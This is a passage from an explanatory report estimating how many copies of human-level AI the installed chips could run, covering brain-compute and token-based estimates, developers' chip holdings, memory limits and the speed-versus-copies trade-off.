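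One copy would then need 100,000 to a million H100s. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a price they considered optimistic, that would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Electricity alone for a million chips would cost about $100,000 an hour. They gave a 16% chance that running costs would fall below $25 an hour by 2043.

The calculator example casts doubt on their factor of 1,000, because reproducing all of a neuron's signals could take much more computing than doing the useful work those signals do. Chess provides some evidence for this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed that a program can play chess far better than any person while using much less computation than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network has under 50 million parameters and a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses.

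An AI could also need more computing than a brain, because early designs are usually poor and chips are poorly suited to some kinds of calculation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare AI and brains to aeroplanes and birds, and they give only an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. That range runs from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is nearly as wide as the one Grace found seven years earlier.

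### Keeping pace with human thought

Language models allow an estimate that doesn't rely on measurements of the brain. It multiplies the number of tokens per second a model must write to keep up with a person's thinking by the computing the model uses per token. Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which is about 8 tokens a second, or 240,000 over an eight-hour day. It chose thinking speed because people think far more than they say or write. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses 7 tokens a second, or about 200,000 a day.

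Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations. At 8 tokens a second, a copy needs about 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the brain figure of 10¹⁵.

Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 is much higher, about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it seems to contain a mistake. He puts GPT-4 at 560 trillion operations per token. At two operations per parameter, that implies 280 trillion parameters, hundreds of times more than Davidson guessed. With 560 *billion* operations, the answer would be 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, in line with the GPT-5 estimate. Aguirre's other figure, 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for Meta's Llama 405B, comes from an Nvidia brochure and is about fifty times the rule-of-thumb estimate. Some of that difference may be chip capacity that sits idle while the model runs.

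This method can mislead because a model's token may accomplish more or less than a token's worth of human thought. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate text using far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On other tasks, a token may accomplish much less. Aguirre estimated that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI, and a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed would therefore take around 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If he used the same inflated figure per token here, the true number is nearer 10¹⁷, but that is still tens of thousands of times the computing needed to produce tokens at the speed of human thought.

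### Tokens per finished task

Computing needs can also be estimated from the tokens a model uses to finish the same work as a person, which avoids having to assume how many tokens equal a human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do a person's working day of work, or 3 to 33 times the number in the thinking-speed method. Spread over eight hours, and using Epoch AI's range for operations per token, that is between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

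Other models can use far more tokens for the same work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, although experts thought a developer could solve all but three of the problems within four hours. Token use also varied when the same model repeated a problem. The longest run typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest, and sometimes up to thirty times as many.

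Human time predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A fixed rate for converting hours to tokens might therefore work for a large mixed workload but be badly wrong for a particular job. Using more tokens also did not reliably help, since accuracy levelled off after a modest increase in tokens and high-token runs often reopened and re-edited the same files.

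Most of the tokens in these runs were input, because an agent works in rounds and the model receives the entire history of the job again in each one. If each of 50 rounds adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens in total. The provider can store and reuse the results of earlier processing, so the repeated text takes little new arithmetic. Multiplying all 2.55 million tokens by the operations per token would therefore greatly overstate the computing. Counting only the tokens the model writes would understate it, because the model also has to process every file at least once.

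#### What an hour of work costs

Prices avoid some of these difficulties because they cover input, output and idle chips, along with the provider's profit. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a METR chart to work out what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour.

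These figures may be too high. METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older one, and Ord suspected that the prices should be several times lower. His method probably also inflates the figures, because a model has to succeed at some much longer tasks to reach a two-hour horizon, and he divides the budget needed for those tasks by only two hours.

Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 an hour for GPT-5 is for a typical hour-long task, while Ord's higher figures are for tasks the model could only just do. The comparison is still useful because the first system able to do a whole job would probably be working near its limit too, so its first copies could be much more expensive than later ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies to Ord that such costs don't last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly. Ord compared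 only models that were the best available when they came out, so his figures couldn't capture that drop.

A newer measurement suggests that there may be no single rate for converting hours of human work into tokens. METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent, and tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The Decoder reports that this represents about 16 hours' work at $150 an hour, and that six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best model was thus better value than an expert for up to about 22 hours' pay, and above that people achieved more improvement for the same money. For research of this kind, multiplying the tokens for one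 hour by a thousand is a poor way to estimate the tokens needed for a thousand hours.

#### Failed attempts and checking

Most of the human time in the speedrun went into ideas that didn't work, so a fair comparison must also include the agents' failures. *Agent economics* uses an earlier analysis by Ord, in which an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

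The average number of attempts per success is one divided by the chance of success, so these tasks take an average of 2, 4 and 16 attempts. If token use rises in proportion to task length, 16 attempts at a four-hour task use as many tokens as 64 hours of work. The agent then needs 16 times as much computing per hour of finished work as an estimate based only on successful runs would give. The true figure may be higher, because Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved.

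Dividing the job into parts or using a better agent can reduce this sharply. If somebody can divide the job into four one-hour parts and check each one, the agent needs about 8 one-hour attempts instead of 16 four-hour ones. A better agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks would complete about 71% of four-hour tasks and need only about 1.4 attempts at each. *Agent economics* treats this half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, as the only parameter that matters much.

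Retrying also depends on recognising a failure. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that on complex tasks the main cost is human checking rather than computing. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt, checking 16 attempts takes four hours, as long as doing the job. Bai and colleagues used problems with automatic tests, so their token counts don't include checking by people. Much other work has no such tests. A second copy can do the checking, but its tokens then belong in the total.

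### One budget, many answers

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI could devote about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to running models, and that this produced around 19 trillion tokens. The table divides that daily compute by each requirement, assuming every worker is active eight hours a day. It leaves out failed attempts and checking.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per worker | Workers on 10²⁵ FLOP a day |
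|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed, 240,000 tokens a day | 4 × 10¹² | 80 million |
| Finished software tasks, 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Moravec's brain estimate | 3 × 10¹³ | 12 million |
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 3.5 million |
| Cotra's synapse count | 10¹⁵ | 350,000 |
| Median of the published brain estimates | 10¹⁸ | 350 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 3 at most |
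| Brain simulation including chemistry | 10²⁵ | One brain for one second |

The figures in the two token rows assume about 530 billion operations per token, near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. At 100 billion operations per token, the figures would be about five times higher.

Epoch AI combined the two token methods into a median of 7 million workers, and wrote that a count based on the brain would be around 500 times smaller. By its own figures, the brain count is only about 60 times smaller, because the budget can run about 116,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Even that gap is too large, because the brain count assumes that each brain runs day and night, while the token count assumes that each worker works eight hours a day. With eight hours for both, the budget supports 350,000 brain-based workers, which is 20 times fewer than the token count.

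A factor of 20 is small beside the uncertainty in either method. The high brain estimates are harder to reconcile with the evidence from tasks. GPT-5 did hours of programming with roughly a millionth, or less, of the computing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a human-level mind would need. Their estimate was for an AI able to do nearly all valuable work, which GPT-5 was not, and o3's puzzle results show how much computing a model can use on problems that are hard for it. But it would be strange if the rest of a programmer's job took a million times as much computing as the part GPT-5 could already do.

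For an AI that does a whole job reasonably well, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker seems the most defensible range. The lower end is based on finished software tasks, and the upper end allows for retries and for work near the limit of a model's ability. The first such system could need more.

### Memory can run out first

These figures cover only arithmetic, but a copy also needs memory. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, roughly what a person would accumulate at 100 bits a second for 25 years. In June 2024 he raised that limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He didn't change his odds for the gaming PC, although 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed the PC would have.

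He also says he may be wrong that the brain's synapses store so little. An AI that needed memory in proportion to the number of synapses would need 10 to 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy would fill the memory of 125 to 1,250 H100s, while its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of arithmetic would use a twentieth of one chip's peak speed.

Copies can share a model's parameters, but each needs its own memory for the history of its job. Epoch AI acknowledges that when histories are long, memory usually limits how fast a model can write, and that its estimate accounts for this only roughly, by assuming low utilisation.

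Memory could be tight on the OpenAI budget. At 8 tokens a second each, about 26 million copies could run at once on 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimated the hardware behind that budget at about 480,000 H100-equivalents. If these were all actual H100s, they would have 38 million gigabytes of memory in total, or less than 1.5 gigabytes per copy, before subtracting the memory needed for the model's parameters. A tenth as many copies running ten times as fast would write the same number of tokens, and each could have nearly 15 gigabytes.

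## How many copies the installed hardware could run

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

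The stock is now much larger. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as many, or 33 million, the total will be a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Li's figure for the growth of raw capacity, 2.6-fold in a year, gives nearly the same total.

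Shipments of Google's TPUs also fit this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts them at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a little over a fifth of the industry's sales for the quarter, close to the roughly one quarter of the world's AI computing that Google owned at the end of 2025.

Computing capacity is growing so fast that over 60% of what exists at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old, so any estimate of how many copies it could run goes out of date within months.

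By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Who uses the chips

The developers most likely to build a human-level system use less than half of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of them at the end of 2025:

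| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million then running. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that generate images or choose which posts people see on Instagram.

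The evidence behind these figures is strongest for OpenAI, which has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from power capacity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the arithmetic capacity of 2.5 H100s, so the same power would run the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI infers OpenAI's mixture of chips from what Nvidia was selling while OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

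The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its hardware late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. Two Amazon campuses that appear to serve Anthropic together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rents a lot of hardware elsewhere, so a total above a million is believable.

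Both companies have kept growing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### How much one developer could take over

Suppose OpenAI had finished a human-level system on the last day of 2025. About half of its chips, or 870,000 H100-equivalents, would have been running models for customers. If those chips reached 10% of their peak speed, and each AI worker needed 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for eight hours a day, they could have done the work of between 500,000 and 50 million people. Using them this way would have meant cutting off ChatGPT's billion or so users. If OpenAI had also stopped its research, it could have run about twice as many workers.

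The same calculation for every AI chip then running in the world gives 10 million to nearly a billion workers. So if OpenAI could have used everyone else's chips too, it could have had up to 18 times as many workers as its own customer-serving chips allow.

Most of those chips are already in use. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning hardware to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements that earn its revenue. Long rental contracts tie up much of the rest. But a developer whose copies earned more than the chips' rent could outbid the current users, and it would then add copies until it ran out of chips or profitable work.

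A company that was pulling ahead of its rivals might still be able to rent hardware from them. In 2026, SpaceX's AI business, which builds models that compete with Anthropic's, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. SpaceX might have been less willing if Anthropic had just announced a system that could do anybody's job, and a government might then have stepped in too.

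Amazon, Google and Microsoft run models from OpenAI or Anthropic in their own data centres and sell access to them, so some of the chips running a developer's models are outside its control. The hardware Microsoft uses for OpenAI's models may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, by Epoch AI's high estimate. Installing a new model there would probably be quick, but OpenAI may not be able to choose what work those machines do.

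#### Security, networks and old chips

Every data centre that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, and anybody who stole them could run the model. A developer that feared theft would keep a human-level system in a few well-guarded buildings and run fewer copies. OpenAI and Anthropic are less cautious today and let their cloud partners host their models. That could change quickly for a model that any government would want to steal.

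Slow networks are less of an obstacle to running many copies than to training a model. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so ten scattered clusters are a poor substitute for one large one. Copies working on separate jobs don't need to exchange anything, so only the chips that jointly hold one set of parameters need fast connections.

A large model, though, may need more chips than one server holds. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, takes up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Eight H100s, the usual number in a server, have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

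Older chips can therefore run fewer copies than their H100-equivalents suggest. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a system built from H200s, which are H100s with more memory. Each GB300 also uses about 50% more power than an H200, so it would run up to 30 times as many agents, although it has only about 2.5 times the arithmetic capacity.

Nvidia has an interest in the comparison, but memory explains a good part of the gap. The model used was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose parameters would fill more than two-thirds of the roughly 1,100 gigabytes on eight H200s. A rack of 72 GB300s has over 20,000 gigabytes and may need to hold the parameters only once.

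Old chips are a shrinking part of the stock, which helps the developer. Nvidia had sold about 4 million H100s and H200s outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Those chips provided about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they would provide less than a tenth of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that one newer chip, the B300, now makes up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells.

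A developer could probably switch the chips that serve its customers to running copies within weeks. If OpenAI had done that and rented an equal number of chips, it would have had about a tenth of the world's running AI hardware. That share seems a reasonable guess for what a developer could use in the first few months.

That fraction is likely to rise. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the industry each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects this because the two companies earn more from each chip than other users do and can outbid them. A single company could then use a third of the world's AI hardware to run digital minds without asking anyone else.

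### Estimates from 2016 to 2024

Grace's 2016 estimate deliberately ignored all these obstacles. Her range, from 200 minds to 7 million, used the lower of two figures for the world's computing capacity. The higher figure, 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, gives 1,500 minds with the median estimate of the brain's computing power and 50 million with the lowest.

At the end of 2025, AI chips alone, equivalent to 16 million H100s, had a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is more than 20 times the upper figure for her total, although at a lower precision. Dividing it by the same two brain estimates gives about 1 billion minds or about 30,000. The choice between the two brain estimates changes the answer more than nine years of hardware growth did.

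Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, left the brain out of it. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, he forecast that AI developers would have fleets of tens of millions of GPUs by 2027, measured in A100s, the chip before the H100. He then used prices to turn chips into tokens:

1. An A100 costs about $1 an hour to use.
2. At GPT-4's price of about $0.03 per thousand tokens, $1 buys 33,000 tokens.
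3. Tens of millions of chips therefore write about a trillion tokens an hour.
4. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so the fleet matches about 200 million people working day and night.

Keeping half of the chips for experiments left 100 million human-equivalents.

His hardware forecast has held up well. An A100 has about a third of an H100's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 5.5 million A100s at the end of 2025. If it quadruples its computing capacity in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, it will have about 22 million.

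His figure for human thought looks much too low. Epoch AI's estimate of thinking speed is about five times higher, which would cut his 100 million copies to 20 million. Using the number of tokens GPT-5 needed to finish a day's programming lowers the total to between 600,000 and 6 million. But he probably overestimated the cost of tokens. SemiAnalysis found that a B200 can run DeepSeek's large open model for $0.06 per million tokens, while his calculation implies a price of $30 for GPT-4. These two errors push in opposite directions, so his 100 million could still be about right.

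Amodei's estimate of "millions of instances", also from 2024, covers only the hardware in the cluster used to train the model. He expected clusters of the necessary size by about 2027. Because he expected each copy to work much faster than a person, the copies could do as much work as those in Aschenbrenner's forecast, though there would be far fewer of them.

### Seven million workers at OpenAI

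Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate started from the roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI already had, of which about 480,000 were running models for customers. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first divided the available computing power by the operations needed per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each to get 16 trillion, then added a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software, for a total of 20 trillion.

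Combining the two gave 19 trillion tokens a day, the figure used to calculate the count of 7 million workers. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day around the same time, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

The traffic calculation measures tokens that OpenAI was already selling, and its result falls near the middle of the range that the chips could produce. Most of the computing capacity counted as 7 million workers was therefore already in use, answering questions and writing emails for ChatGPT's users. To use it for anything else, OpenAI would have had to stop serving those users or get more tokens out of the same chips.

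The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750. Little of this uncertainty comes from the number of chips, since Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's whole fleet ran only from 800,000 to 1.4 million. Most of it comes from how many operations each token takes and how many tokens a day's work requires.

At about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported about 230 million workers. That rate is probably too high for long jobs, because programming needs far more memory per worker than short chats do.

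### Counting agents by memory

A year later Epoch AI made memory the starting point. The reason, Li and Bye explain, is that factories can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip's processor, and this shortage limits how many AI chips anyone can build. A forecast of memory shipments can therefore also be used to forecast chip production.

Epoch AI took the projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, converted them into the number of GB300-equivalent chips they could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. For example, a GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 288 million gigabytes would be enough for a million chips. If each ran two agents, there would be 2 million agents.

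The installed hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, it could run about 1.9 billion, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as the upper bound.

#### Agents per chip

The number of agents per chip is the hardest input to get, but engineers can measure it for an open model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, does this with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a system and adds more sessions until the system can no longer maintain a required speed for each agent. In the round that Nvidia reported, the required speeds were 20 and 60 tokens a second.

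Replaying whole sessions matters because a coding agent's history may grow over hundreds of rounds. While the agent waits for a program to finish, the chip can serve other agents, but the system must either keep the waiting agent's history in memory or reprocess it later. A test with short questions would give a much higher count of copies.

Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because they don't have the parameters. Epoch AI also used the cost of an agent-hour, a method that doesn't require them. If a chip costs $6 an hour and running an agent costs $3 an hour, the chip must be serving about two agents. But the prices customers see include profit. If half the price is profit, treating the whole price as cost gives half the true number of agents.

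#### A check on the result

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chip makers will sell about 130 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 50 million GB300s. Each GB300 would run between 0.6 and 3.3 agents with a leading model, or about 37 with DeepSeek's. An agent with a leading model would take up roughly 90 to 450 gigabytes of memory, including its share of the parameters, and a DeepSeek agent about 8.

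Those numbers are plausible. In the earlier calculation, 26 million copies of GPT-5 shared OpenAI's chips, and each had less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for a short conversation but not for a week of work on one project, so the later estimate seems better suited to a workforce.

The count also includes hardware that doesn't exist yet. Memory makers have to deliver as much as forecast, and Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could then delay the chips' use. Fifty million GB300s would need about 110 gigawatts, nearly 60 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Newer designs will do more computation per watt, but it would be surprising if every chip shipped by December 2027 were running by then. The count also assumes that all the chips run agents, leaving none for training or research.

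### Whether there would be work for them

The philosopher Derek Shiller has separately estimated the supply of and demand for digital minds, and he thinks computing is unlikely to be the hard limit on their number. The revenue figures in Li and Bye support him, at least for the next few years. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. If a fifth of the projected hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, so $1 trillion of sales would use only 4% to 8% of the hardware.

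An estimate of 75 million agents is near the middle of Epoch AI's range. If a fifth of them worked for customers around the clock, they would work about 130 billion hours a year and charge about $28 an hour. The 100 million knowledge workers in the United States work roughly 200 billion hours a year. Customers would therefore have to find new tasks for the agents, or give them tasks people now do, equal to about two-thirds of American knowledge work.

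Prices could fall a long way to make that happen. If there are 50 million chips, the revenue in Li and Bye's calculation is $29 to $58 per chip-hour, while AIMultiple's median list price for renting a B200 is about $8. Across most of that range, developers could charge a quarter as much and still pay for the hardware. A cut from $28 an hour to $7 would make many more jobs worth paying for.

The present shortage, in which agents use every available chip, doesn't necessarily contradict this. Chips can be scarce at today's prices even if there wouldn't be enough work for ten times as many.

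Shiller's view is harder to accept for the period just after human-level software arrives. Today's agents can do only some of the tasks in most jobs, so demand for them is a poor guide to demand for a system that could do the whole job. Employers would want many such systems, and nobody could build more chips for months. Hardware would then be the limit for a while, even if it later became plentiful.

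### Why the totals differ

| Date | Hardware counted | Requirement per copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace | All the world's computers, 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s (lowest brain estimate) to 10¹⁸ (median) | 200 to 50 million minds |
| 2024, Aschenbrenner | Half of a fleet of tens of millions of A100s, expected in 2027 | 6,000 tokens an hour | 100 million human-equivalents |
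| 2024, Amodei | The cluster that trains the model, about 2027 | Not given | Millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times human speed |
| 2025, Epoch AI | OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 2026, Epoch AI | Chips from memory shipped in 2025 through 2027 | One session of a leading model, very roughly 90 to 450 gigabytes | 33 to 171 million agents |
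| 2026, Li and Bye | The same chips | One session of DeepSeek V4 Pro, very roughly 8 gigabytes | 1.9 billion agents |

The gigabyte figures come from the rough check on chip sales, not from Epoch AI.

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different hardware requirements per copy. Grace's result changes by a factor of more than 30,000 with the choice between two brain estimates, but by only 7.5 with the choice between her two figures for the world's hardware. The 2026 estimates assume the same hardware, and replacing a leading model with DeepSeek's multiplies the number of agents by 11 to 58. DeepSeek's agents are less capable, so the increase in finished work would be smaller.

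Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers about 270 times as much computing as its 2025 estimate. Working nonstop, the agents in the 2026 estimate would match the hours of 140 to 700 million employees, which is 20 to 100 times the earlier 7 million. The count grew less than the computing because Epoch AI allowed for long sessions and larger memories in 2026, so each hour of agent work takes up roughly 3 to 14 times as much hardware.

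Epoch AI also used different units in the two years, counting finished work in 2025 and running sessions in 2026. Converting one into the other depends on how many tokens a day of human work takes, which is uncertain. An agent that writes 20 to 60 tokens a second produces 1.7 to 5.2 million tokens in 24 hours. If a day of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, each agent does the work of 0.2 to 6.5 people, and the 33 to 171 million agents would do the work of 7 million to 1.1 billion. Li and Bye convert by hours alone and get 4.2 employees per agent, which is in the upper half of the 0.2 to 6.5 range.

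### Beside the human workforce

Seven million digital workers would add about 0.2% to the world's 3.6 billion employed people. Epoch AI concluded that this was far too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person. Seven million is still more than three times the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer.

The numbers for 2027 are much larger. Agents working the hours of 140 to 700 million employees would add 4% to 20% to the world's working hours, and the DeepSeek agents, working the hours of 8 billion, would more than triple them. Since agents work at computers, it is more useful to compare them with knowledge workers, and even the low figure of 140 million exceeds the 100 million in the United States. A workforce of that size could matter a great deal to office work and still leave farms and building sites short of people.

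Even the smallest estimates are large compared with the workforce at the leading AI developers. Epoch AI put their combined staff at around 10,000 in 2025, and not all of them were researchers. If OpenAI's estimated 7 million digital workers could do research, 1% of them would outnumber that staff seven to one. At the bottom of the 90% interval, which is 400,000 digital workers, 2.5% of them would match the human staff.

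Digital researchers need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. A developer that used all its hardware to run 7 million of them would have none left for experiments. It would do better to run fewer researchers and reserve most of the chips for their experiments.

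## How fast each copy could run

A developer with a fixed number of chips can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. For simulated brains, one mind at ten times human speed should need about as much hardware as ten minds at human speed. A language model running at ten times the speed needs more hardware than ten slower copies, because slow copies can share work that fast ones can't.

### Simulated brains

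The economist Robin Hanson studied this trade-off for brain emulations, or ems, which are detailed simulations of particular people's brains that think as those people do. In his book *The Age of Em*, a kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth of human speed. He argued that hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range, so a kilo-em would cost about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed.

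His reason is that the brain uses an enormous number of slow parts working in parallel. Electronic circuits change state far faster than neurons do, so one circuit can simulate many neurons in turn. To speed up an em, its owner can add circuits and give each one fewer neurons to simulate. Doubling the number of circuits doubles the em's speed, until each circuit simulates only one neuron.

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that this cheap range ends at perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the em nears its maximum speed. *Scales*, a chapter of the book, supports the estimate by comparing signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, over a million times faster than the fastest fibres.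 This gives a million-fold speed-up only if the hardware is about as small as a brain. In a data centre 100 metres long, signals would travel several hundred times as far, and the speed-up would shrink to a factor of a couple of thousand.

Slowing an em down saves less and less money, because it reduces the cost of processors but not of memory. Grace (2015) explains Hanson's reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. If an em at human speed needs $100 of processors and $1 of memory, it would cost $11 at a tenth of human speed, $2 at a hundredth and $1.10 at a thousandth. The last tenfold slowdown saves only 90 cents. Hanson expected the slowest ems to run at about the speed where processors and memory cost the same. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, at which an em would experience little more than a year in the time since the universe began.

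Language models reach this floor much sooner. A copy has to keep the history of its job even while it is paused, and OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives a rough idea of what that costs. For GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a processed prompt costs $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours. Keeping a 100,000-token history for the extra 11.5 hours costs $1, the same as writing 25,000 tokens. If a copy normally writes 40 tokens a second, storing its history costs as much as its writing once it slows to about 1.5% of that speed, so slowing it further saves little.

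### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

To answer a request, a language model first processes all the tokens in the prompt together, as it does in training, and stores some results for each. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the parameters and the stored results from memory again.

Sevilla estimated the world's supply of tokens by modelling both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The hardware is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips that can together fetch 576 terabytes a second from memory. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the calculation goes like this:

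1. Fetching 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds. A single user with the whole rack could therefore get at most about 1,150 tokens a second.
2. The chips can use the same fetch to write a token for a second user. The only extra data is that user's own history, about 280 megabytes, which takes half a microsecond to fetch.
3. Each user also needs about 1.5 microseconds of arithmetic per token written, including a share of the work of reading the prompt.

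With 100 users, each step takes 0.92 milliseconds. Each user's answer is about 5% slower than a single user's would be, but the rack produces 95 times as many tokens per second. Engineers call a group of requests that share each fetch a batch. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, and beyond that a bigger batch slows everyone down without producing more tokens per second.

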